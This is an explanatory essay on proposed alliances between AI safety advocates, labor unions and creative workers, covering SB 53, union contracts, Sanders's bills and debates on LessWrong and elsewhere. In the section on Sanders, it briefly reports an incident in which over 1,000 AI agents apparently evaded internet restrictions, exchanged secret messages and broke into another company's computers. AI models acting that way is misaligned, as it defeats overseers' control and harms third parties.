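# Alliances between AI safety advocates, labor unions and creative workers

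## The three groups and what each wants from AI policy

Three groups have pressed governments and companies to restrain artificial intelligence, for different reasons. AI safety advocates fear that an advanced system could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Labor unions worry about jobs, and about software that schedules, watches and disciplines their members. Actors, writers, musicians, illustrators and other creative workers object that companies copied their work without asking and used it to build products that now compete with them. The three groups often want the same legislators to act against the same companies, so some people in each group have proposed an alliance, while others think it a bad idea.

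The groups overlap. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, recording artists and others, so it belongs to both the labor and creative groups. But many illustrators and novelists work freelance and have no union. They cannot strike or negotiate a contract clause, so their options are copyright law, legislation and public protest.

### Safety advocates

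Safety advocates' demands range from disclosure to prohibition. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is at the milder end. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it with Economic Security California Action, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a document explaining how it assesses its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the risks it finds. The developer must also summarize the results when it releases a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each large developer, rather than the state, sets the risk thresholds that the developer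 must keep to.

The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition doesn't cover lost jobs or copied illustrations.

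SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Some models already fit the ordinary meaning but not the statute's. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the statute's definition every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027.

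The term "open weights" also recurs in these debates. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT on servers it controls. Meta let the public download the weights of its Llama models, which makes them open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them, and Meta cannot recall the downloaded copies.

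Other safety advocates want much more than disclosure. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, launched a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's announcement, defined superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories do not all read the demand the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which sounds closer to a binding standard than to a ban.

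Lifland (2026) replied to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. He called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

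### Unions

The AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, has 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. It mainly wants a say in how employers adopt AI. Its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for employers to negotiate over new technology before they introduce it. For workers who lose their jobs, the federation wants advance notice, income support and retraining. It also wants a human to review automated decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing, and workers to have a right to appeal them.

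The concern with scheduling comes from workplaces where algorithms already set schedules, and these algorithms need not be frontier models. *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (Kullgren, 2023) reports federation president Liz Shuler's example of an algorithm that sets the daily schedules of unionized hotel workers and puts the expensive rooms first, which makes shifts harder and less predictable.

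Few unions oppose AI outright. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) found that unions fairly consistently say the technology could raise productivity and benefit society if workers have a say in how it is used. In practice, their approaches differ a good deal. The American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million over five years from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers among others, have spent years trying to keep a human driver aboard self-driving trucks, but governors in California and Colorado have vetoed the bills the union backed.

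Several unions did agree in opposing federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws. According to Mills Rodrigo, a federal proposal would have barred states from enforcing their own AI regulations, and the Teamsters called it a "power grab by Big Tech". The proposal could have stopped California from enforcing a law like SB 53.

### Creators

Creators want developers to ask permission before training a model on creative work, and to pay for using it. They also want to know what a model was trained on and which content is AI-made. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence* lists bills endorsed by the Writers Guild of America East that reflect these aims. One would make developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Another, the TRAIN Act, would let rightsholders subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer copied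 their work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The guild has also endorsed a Senate bill to label AI-made content.

Performers have a further problem, because a company can copy the person as well as the work. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* defines a digital replica as a copy of someone's voice or likeness made with digital technology. A studio might, for example, scan an extra and then place the scanned figure in a scene the extra never played. A synthetic performer, by contrast, is a computer-generated person who resembles nobody recognizable, such as Tilly Norwood, the "AI actress" who caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025.

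SAG-AFTRA campaigned for two laws on digital replicas that California passed in 2024. AB 2602 voids contract terms that let a replica stand in for a person's own work, unless the contract describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and a lawyer or union represented the person. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone replicates a dead performer.

### How the groups came into contact

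Artists were protesting in large numbers before most safety advocates were. In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on the homepage of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professional film and video game artists. PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) describes how members responded by uploading "No AI Art" images to their portfolios. The most popular was a crossed-out "AI" logo by the artist Alexander Nanitchkov. Within a week, users had posted it thousands of times and it dominated the trending page, according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* (2022) quotes a spokesperson for the site's owner, Epic Games, who replied that ArtStation's guidelines did not prohibit AI tools.

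Hollywood's unions had more leverage. Screenwriters struck from May 2, 2023 until their negotiators reached a tentative deal on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Actors joined them in July, and AI was a main sticking point for both.

The writers won rules about credit and pay. Under the terms summarized by the WGA (2023), AI cannot be a writer, and AI-generated text cannot reduce a human writer's credit. A studio therefore cannot hand someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to, and it must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. The guild won much less on training. It only reserved the right to argue that using members' scripts to train AI breaks the contract or the law.

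The actors fought the studios over scanning. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and then use the replica for any purpose, including AI training. The contract that came out of the strike rules out blanket consent. A producer must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms, and the performer must sign or initial that clause separately. When a principal actor's replica appears in the film it was made for, pay generally depends on how many days the actor would have worked in person. The union got only notice and a right to bargain over synthetic performers. SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced on December 5 that 78 percent of voters had approved the contract, on a turnout of 38 percent.

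Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026. The writers kept their 2023 terms, and studios must now notify the WGA if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The actors wanted producers to pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly tax", but the studios refused. Instead, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, producers who want a synthetic performer in a role that a human could play must show that it brings "significant additional value", which the contract does not define. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages. More than 91 percent of voting members approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

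These terms bind studios but not a company that trains a model on films and scripts it found elsewhere. This is a large part of why creators then turned to legislatures and courts, where safety advocates were already working.

For most of their history, safety advocates relied on insider lobbying. They took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and tried to persuade the people in charge. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Meanwhile, investors and technology executives put more than $100 million into a network of political committees that supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda".

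Partly in response, some advocates turned to outsider campaigning, using protests, advertising and petitions to build public pressure. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. FLI launched a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign in February 2026. But the crowds at protests have been small. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that hundreds of people joined a London march with PauseAI UK in November 2026. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) gives the organizers' own count of about 90 people at a Berlin rally that month. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

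Campaigners, unlike inside lobbyists, need large numbers of supporters, and unions have millions of members. Even so, in late 2025 Transformer reported little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbors protesting a data center and researchers writing about superintelligence. By March 2026 there was at least a shared document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which carries the logos of SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute alongside those of FLI and PauseAI.

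### Where the demands meet

In the table below, "overlap" means that at least two groups want much the same thing. "Compatible" means that one group could get what it wants with no obvious loss to the others, and "conflict" means that at least one other group would have to give up something it wants.

| Demand | Safety advocates | Unions | Creators | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal preemption of state AI laws | Need it for laws like SB 53 | Several lobbied for it | Need it for state replica laws | Overlap |
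| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, at AI developers | Yes, in any workplace that uses AI | No common demand | Overlap |
| Disclosure | Safety tests and incidents | AI used to manage workers | Training data, AI-made content | Overlap in principle, but each wants different facts |
| Consent and pay for training | No common position | AFL-CIO supports it | Central demand | Overlap between unions and creators |
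| Control of digital replicas | No common position | AFL-CIO supports it | Central demand for performers | Overlap between unions and creators |
| Bargaining over AI; human review of firing | No common position | Central demand | Wanted by those with unions | Compatible with safety rules |
| Pause in AI development, or ban on superintelligence | Central demand for some | Threatens work for some members | Pulls against income from training licenses | Conflict for some |
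| Limits on narrow automation, such as driverless trucks | FLI favors narrow AI tools | Central demand for the Teamsters | Many oppose image generators | Possible conflict |

The camps are also divided internally. Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, wrote in 2025 that AI and the energy transition had created a "historic opportunity to grow" his union, whose members wire data centers and power plants. A long pause would presumably reduce that work. For the Teamsters, FLI's statement does too little, because a ban on superintelligence would still allow driverless trucks, which are nowhere near superintelligent.

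## The case for a broad coalition

Some campaigners know about these conflicts and want an alliance anyway, because they think safety advocates will lose without one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, sets out their argument through interviews with three organizers. ("Normies" are people outside the AI world.) The argument has five steps:

1. Experts who rely on persuasion cannot match the AI industry's money.
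2. Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and the organized groups that show up will shape the result.
3. Most people rank extinction low among their worries about AI, so it won't build a mass movement by itself.
4. The harms people feel now and the catastrophe that safety advocates fear have the same cause, which is companies that answer to nobody.
5. Safety advocates should therefore join the people who are already angry, and campaign on their grievances too.

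The two sides' resources are certainly lopsided. Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people. But safety groups helped pass SB 53 without a mass movement, so persuasion can apparently win disclosure rules. The premise that they need a mass movement is more convincing for a pause, which would cost the companies far more.

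The third step relies on surveys such as a 2025 Seismic poll, in which existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic. But people can rank a danger last and still believe in it. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity.

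### Who makes the case

Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, argues for a coalition mainly as a way to gain power. He told Transformer that safety advocates will never outweigh the industry unless they ally with constituencies that can add to their influence. He follows a common rule among left-wing organizers, "center the most impacted", because those people are "going to fight the hardest". He calls lost jobs, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" gathering power in their companies. He thinks safety advocates have been fighting this concentration of power all along, but have called it something else.

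His employer, Humans First, is an unusual place for a left-wing organizer to work. According to *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, it belongs to Amy Kremer, whose earlier group organized the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021.

John Sherman, a former television and video producer from Baltimore, came to the subject through a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Sherman now runs the AI Risk Network. Extinction is still his main concern, but he wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio: the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, and a teenager is doing who knows what on ChatGPT. Sherman would recruit all of them, and have them talk to their own neighbors. He also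 wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business", which would give customers a role as well as voters. (The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, briefly employed him and parted ways with him over violent language.)

Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains people to make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He grew up in India and doubts that a small, homogeneous field can devise solutions that benefit people it never hears from. He therefore thinks newcomers should change what the field works on, whereas Sherman mostly needs them to carry a message about extinction. Singh also complains that his colleagues want proof before they try anything. Nobody can offer it, because there is no earlier success to measure.

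Team Human's petition page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, is an example of using popular messengers. Its backers include the YouTube channels of Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, and the group claims a combined following of more than 300 million subscribers. On the page, the group lists scams, deepfakes and artists competing with copies of themselves, then asks visitors to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", so a visitor who came because of deepfakes would be signing for a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety delivers the signatures to lawmakers.

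FLI envisions a wider coalition than McCoy's and names fewer opponents. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's Anthony Aguirre described the movement as an "immune response" to a race to replace humans. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, also spoke of a "race to replace" when he presented *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The idea of replacement covers both illustrators losing commissions and humanity losing control, and it lets religious conservatives join without endorsing an attack on billionaires. That may also suit FLI, which was launched with $10 million from Elon Musk and later received about $665 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, according to World Socialist Web Site.

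Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations. Its steering committee includes FLI, the research institute Mila, Omidyar, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty, but no unions.

Leigh Phillips makes a socialist version of this case in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). He disagrees with leftists who dismiss talk of AI danger as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the technology's power and so helps to sell it. He wants labor power and state regulation to work as a "pincer movement", and asks the left to stop treating whistleblowers as tech bros and construction workers as class traitors.

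### Sanders and the union leaders

Senator Bernie Sanders has done more than anyone else to bring the two camps into contact. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit led by Soares that has warned about superintelligence for decades. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt or slow the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

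On April 16 Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with the leaders of six labor organizations, behind a lectern that read "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS". He opened by renewing his call for a moratorium on data centers, according to AFT, the teachers' federation. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that only two of the leaders explicitly supported any slowdown, and only in building data centers. Wilkins, in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, wrongly wrote that the leaders had joined Sanders in calling for a pause on AI development.

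| Leader | Organization | What the leader called for | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liz Shuler | AFL-CIO | AI protections in union contracts, federal safeguards | No explicit support |
| Shawn Fain | United Auto Workers | A fair share of the gains for workers | No explicit support |
| Randi Weingarten | American Federation of Teachers | National rules, with humans in charge | Said in May that her union did not back it |
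| Becky Pringle | National Education Association | No replacement of teachers by robots | No explicit support |
| Sara Nelson | Association of Flight Attendants | Regulation before further expansion | Backed a slowdown; union had not formally endorsed the bill |
| Jamie Brown | National Nurses United | Limits on untested AI in hospitals | Union endorsed the bill |

Most of the speeches were about jobs. The Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs* reports that Fain compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which he blames for the decline of the industrial Midwest after politicians had promised shared prosperity and retraining. Sanders argued that the country shouldn't throw millions of people out of work without a plan.

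By September, Sanders was basing his argument on the risk of losing control of AI. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), he described an incident at OpenAI, as others had explained it to him, in which more than 1,000 AI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and broke into another company's computers. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that later that month he unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place.

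It is unclear how much the Berkeley meeting influenced this, but Sanders's opponents stayed the same. He attacked "AI oligarchs" over jobs in April, and *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) quotes him in September refusing to leave humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". His rhetoric expresses McCoy's fourth premise in campaign language.

### Does a shared opponent produce a shared demand?

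The argument depends mostly on that fourth premise, which is also the weakest of the five because two groups can blame the same company and still want different laws.

Some of these groups don't have the same opponent. The hotel workers in Shuler's example are opposing a hotel that uses a scheduling algorithm, and no rule about superintelligence would affect it. For electricians, AI companies are customers. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. North America's Building Trades Unions, a group of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on building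 data centers.

At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, delegates passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people, and speakers denounced surveillance software and digital replicas. But Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, and others opposed Sanders's moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Delegates instead called for union labor on data center projects, for tech companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, for intellectual property protections, and for disclosure when employers use AI in hiring. Nelson told Bloomberg Law that this fell short.

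The disagreement affected a bill in Maine. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that unions there supported a proposal to study limits on data centers until lawmakers added a temporary ban on new ones. The governor then vetoed the bill. The unions may not have caused the veto, but the case fits McCoy's second premise, that organized constituencies shape legislation, although here they used their influence against a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported in May that unions had also opposed data center standards proposed in Illinois and an end to Virginia's tax exemption for the industry.

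FLI ran into a similar problem in September when it held the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches in Washington. Shuler, Weingarten and SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland appeared on the same program as Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Both men attacked tech oligarchs, but Sanders asked for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI entirely. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concluded that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not necessarily on what these should be. House Speaker Mike Johnson had objected days earlier that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

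The best evidence for the coalition's side is the change in AFT president Weingarten's position. In May she distanced her union from the data center moratorium, telling reporters "We did not call for the moratorium" and saying she was deferring to the AFL-CIO. In September, VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quoted her saying that warnings about rogue AI were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". On December 1, Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until independently verified safeguards exist. She also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify and improve themselves. Her position is now close to Sanders's bill, and she leads a union that has nearly 2 million members and takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic.

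So demands can converge, though perhaps not for the reason the argument gives. Weingarten complains about commercial competition and disregard for workers, but she was already complaining about billionaires in April, when she wanted only safeguards. People inside the AI companies then issued public warnings, and she cites the fears of "the very people building the most advanced systems". Sanders, too, shifted his focus from jobs to extinction, partly because of an alarming incident and expert testimony. Anger at the companies brought both of them together with safety advocates, but persuasion by experts probably explains much of the rest of their shift. It may also have helped that a pause on frontier models, unlike a ban on data centers, does not directly stop an electrician's current job.

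### Unions inside the AI companies

Another proposal is to organize the people who build AI instead of working through existing unions. *Unions for AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that engineers and data scientists are hard to replace, so they could bargain for a pause or for slower, more careful work, and strike if they didn't get it. Because unions often negotiate with several employers at once, they could slow competing companies together, so no single company would have to fall behind. A union could also protect employees who report dangers.

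The author wonders whether such well-paid workers would want to unionize, whom the union should admit, and what would happen if AI workers unionized in some countries but not others. A second post on the forum, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, makes a similar case but concedes that it may be "a complete pipe dream" in the American political climate.

Readers raised a more basic objection, that AI workers may not want to slow down. Many like cutting-edge work, and some own shares in their employer. One commenter who had talked to staff at major AI companies thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. The first author replied that a company that has to bargain with its staff would probably be more cautious than one that doesn't, whatever the staff think individually. He knew of no union that had ever put acceleration first. Building trades unions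 have since come close by lobbying to keep data center construction going because their members need the work, and engineers with stock options have much the same incentive.

A commenter who liked the idea also doubted that unions could spread through the tech industry within five years, and noted that AI may weaken the bargaining position of the people who build it as it takes over their tasks. If only one company unionized, a competitor without a union could take the lead. American law makes such uneven unionization hard to avoid, because a union that wins 49 percent of the vote at a company gets no legal protection there.

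The commenter instead suggested an association across companies and countries, modeled on the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It wouldn't need a majority at any company, so it could grow quickly and put pressure on all the companies at once. Its members would lack a union's legal protection and would have to hope that public scrutiny deterred their employers from firing them.

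## The case against, and the case for cooperating one bill at a time

Doubts about an alliance emerged soon after the artists' protests began. On December 26, 2022, a few weeks after "No AI Art" images filled ArtStation, Matthew Barnett posted *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* on LessWrong, a forum that has long hosted debates about AI risk. Some of his friends thought safety advocates should side with the artists, whatever the artists' reasons, because anything that slowed AI would gain time. Barnett (2022) argued that siding with them would probably backfire.

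He called people who want to restrict AI to protect livelihoods "neo-luddites." He didn't share their aim, since he thought nearly free, personalized entertainment was worth more than the income artists would lose. But he was writing for readers who wanted to delay AI, and he had some sympathy with delay himself.

### Why slowing AI is not one lever

Barnett starts from the premise that developers need compute (chips and the time to run them), data and better algorithms. A law that restricts one of these still lets developers improve the other two, so its value depends on which one it restricts.

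One danger is an "overhang". If a law restricts data for five years while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers could make several years of progress at once when the law ends, leaving everyone else little time to adjust. Barnett mentions this but is more concerned that restrictions shape the AI that people build. A shortage of compute would lead to different systems than a shortage of data, and some systems are easier to align, meaning to give the goals their makers intended. He wants laws that favor those systems, whereas artists want laws that protect their income, which would help safety only by coincidence.

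Bad laws can also be hard to replace. Barnett imagines Congress rewriting copyright so that companies could train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from 95 years ago. Alignment researchers, who can now get almost any data that isn't private, might lose access to data they turn out to need.

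He did not object to a safety advocate saying "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". But he did object to advocates campaigning for the artists' own policies on the grounds that they were "better than nothing", and he also found this mildly dishonest. He expected advocates to get chances to regulate AI openly because of the risk of extinction, which he called "quite a natural thing to care about".

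### What his readers answered

A commenter called scasper replied that nobody had proposed adopting the artists' agenda, which Barnett had argued against, and that working with artists for a specific purpose was different. Scasper also thought that even badly targeted laws could slow dangerous work. If copyright rules made image generators more expensive to build and sell, AI companies would earn less, research that might feed into riskier systems would slow, and courts would have precedents to apply to other kinds of AI. Lauro Langosco agreed that slower progress was the direct effect of restricting data, while harm to alignment was more speculative.

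Scasper's most useful point was that showing a law makes alignment research harder isn't enough, because the same law also hampers the research that makes AI dangerous. Barnett needed to explain concretely how alignment would suffer more. Quintin Pope came closest to doing so. He argued that language models pick up human values by imitating what people write, so a narrower set of writers would pass on fewer of the subtler values. Another commenter, Jsevillamol, doubted that copyright law would matter much, because the data most useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, is mostly not public.

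Barnett's example also went further than what the artists were asking for. According to a commenter called c.trout, visual artists wanted companies to get their permission and pay them, and nobody was proposing to stop companies from collecting ordinary web text.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gave a reason to think that a stricter limit isn't always a safer one. She supposes that today's methods could reach transformative AI only by brute force, with unsafe results. Better algorithms would need fewer resources, but making them safe would cost extra. To put invented numbers on this, say brute force takes 100 units of compute and data, an efficient but unsafe design takes 30, and an efficient safe design takes 50:

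- A legal cap of 70 blocks brute force and leaves room for the safe design.
- A cap of 40 allows only the unsafe one.
- A cap of 20 blocks everything and buys time. But if legislators then raise it gradually, it passes through the range from 30 to 50, where only unsafe AI is possible.

Kosoy thought this ordering was likely but called her overall conclusion uncertain. Her model supports Barnett's claim that details matter, but it also makes his standard very hard to meet, because nobody knows where the thresholds are.

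Davidmanheim objected that abstract rules about whom to ally with have little to do with how people decide on actual policies. Barnett conceded that he had been vague. He said he wouldn't fund the artists' lobbying effort but wasn't asking anyone to refuse all collaboration. Davidmanheim agreed with him about the funding. As an example of judging policies separately, Jsevillamol went through three laws that artists seemed likely to want. He thought labels on AI-made content were slightly good for safety, and he was undecided about opt-in training and about denying copyright to AI-generated images.

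By the end, Barnett and several of his critics disagreed less than his title suggests. His remaining claim, that safety advocates should check artists' rules before supporting them, is hard to dispute.

### The exception for short timelines

Barnett allowed one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Advocates might then have little choice but to join vaguely friendly groups and help them pass poorly designed laws, a strategy he called "desperate, but sensible".

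Some forecasts now fall well inside that limit. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, from spring 2026, reports one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario. His median forecast was that by mid-2028 a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed more than 150 economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters. Most expected AI to be significantly more capable by 2030, though the economists didn't expect unprecedented economic fallout soon.

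On Barnett's reasoning, anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's date should be more willing to make alliances. The worry about lock-in becomes weaker, because there is less time in which a better law could replace a bad one. But a law that doesn't affect frontier training is still irrelevant on a short timeline, and advocates have fewer months to work on it.

The exception also depended on advocates having nothing better to support. They now have Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill, which his office calls the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. It is close to the openly safety-based regulation Barnett hoped for, although it is still far from becoming law. So the case for a desperate alliance is weaker than it would seem from the short forecasts alone.

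### Leicht's objection to a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, worries about what happens to safety advocates inside a large movement. In February 2025 Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, predicted that jobs would crowd out other AI issues, because voters notice unemployment and politicians already have policies for it. He saw three options for safety advocates:

| Option | Main cost, according to Leicht |
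|---|---|
| Side with workers whom AI threatens | Pro-technology officials become harder to persuade |
| Side with the technology's backers | A public backlash against AI hits safety advocates too |
| Stay out of the fight | Neither party has much reason to pay for costly safety measures, and a few groups that break ranks can spoil neutrality for the rest |

He didn't choose among them then, but that September, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argued against building a popular movement. He agrees with the organizers that worry about extinction won't attract enough people on its own, and expects them to recruit through concerns about jobs, inequality, the environment and big tech. Those members will judge the movement by whether it wins what it asked for when they joined.

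Safety policy is a poor fit for this because the right policy to ask for keeps changing. Leicht's examples are campaigns to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and to regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Both would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and point to falling deaths to show that they are still making progress. AI safety advocates have no similar measure of extinction risk, so when they change their demands, members may feel betrayed and move to related causes that are easier to explain and win.

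He expects safety advocates to lose when bargaining involves trade-offs, because labor and environmental groups, in a remark that Transformer quotes, "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks". For example, the sponsors of a bill that contains both a retraining fund and mandatory tests for frontier models might have to drop one to get it through committee. Unions could campaign against a legislator who cut the fund, but hardly anyone could do that over the tests.

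Leicht also thinks a movement would weaken the field's authentic public support and expert credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws, he believes because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety funders had visibly organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it manufactured. Experts would also get the blame for whatever protesters said.

Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" of the safety field. McCoy said that if the field won't take part in ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". Both men fear legislation without safety provisions. Leicht expects a big coalition to trade the provisions away, while McCoy expects legislators never to include them unless a coalition insists.

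McCoy's argument is stronger than Leicht's on expensive measures, because Leicht himself had written that a slowdown was unlikely to pass through backroom consensus. But McCoy doesn't explain what would stop a larger partner from giving up the frontier tests in return for the retraining fund.

The record so far supports each of them in part. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data center bill would lift its ban once Congress passed laws making AI "safe and effective", among other conditions, but it doesn't define either word. Sanders spoke about extinction at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" too, but about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. In August her chief of staff pointed to the data center moratorium and declined to comment on halting AI itself, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Leicht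 predicted this drift, but Sanders moved in the opposite direction, from data centers to a ban on superintelligence.

Neither case tests the prediction about bargaining, because neither bill has reached the point where sponsors must give something up to pass it. That may happen soon. In the summer 2026 ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht expected that from 2027 both parties would feel they had to act on AI, with job loss among the leading issues.

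### Cooperation without a shared platform

Leicht wants safety advocates to work with others, and his 2025 essay recommends narrow organizations that can each credibly represent one constituency. He names labor and artists' copyright as possible subjects. His model is Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, which made progress by combining youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Such groups can help "from policy fight to policy fight" without committing anyone to a common program.

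In bill-by-bill cooperation, groups support one measure together, each for its own reasons. Academics proposed something similar years ago. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that favors a broad coalition, lists proposals by Prunkl and Whittlestone, Stix and Maas, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for narrower cooperation between people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

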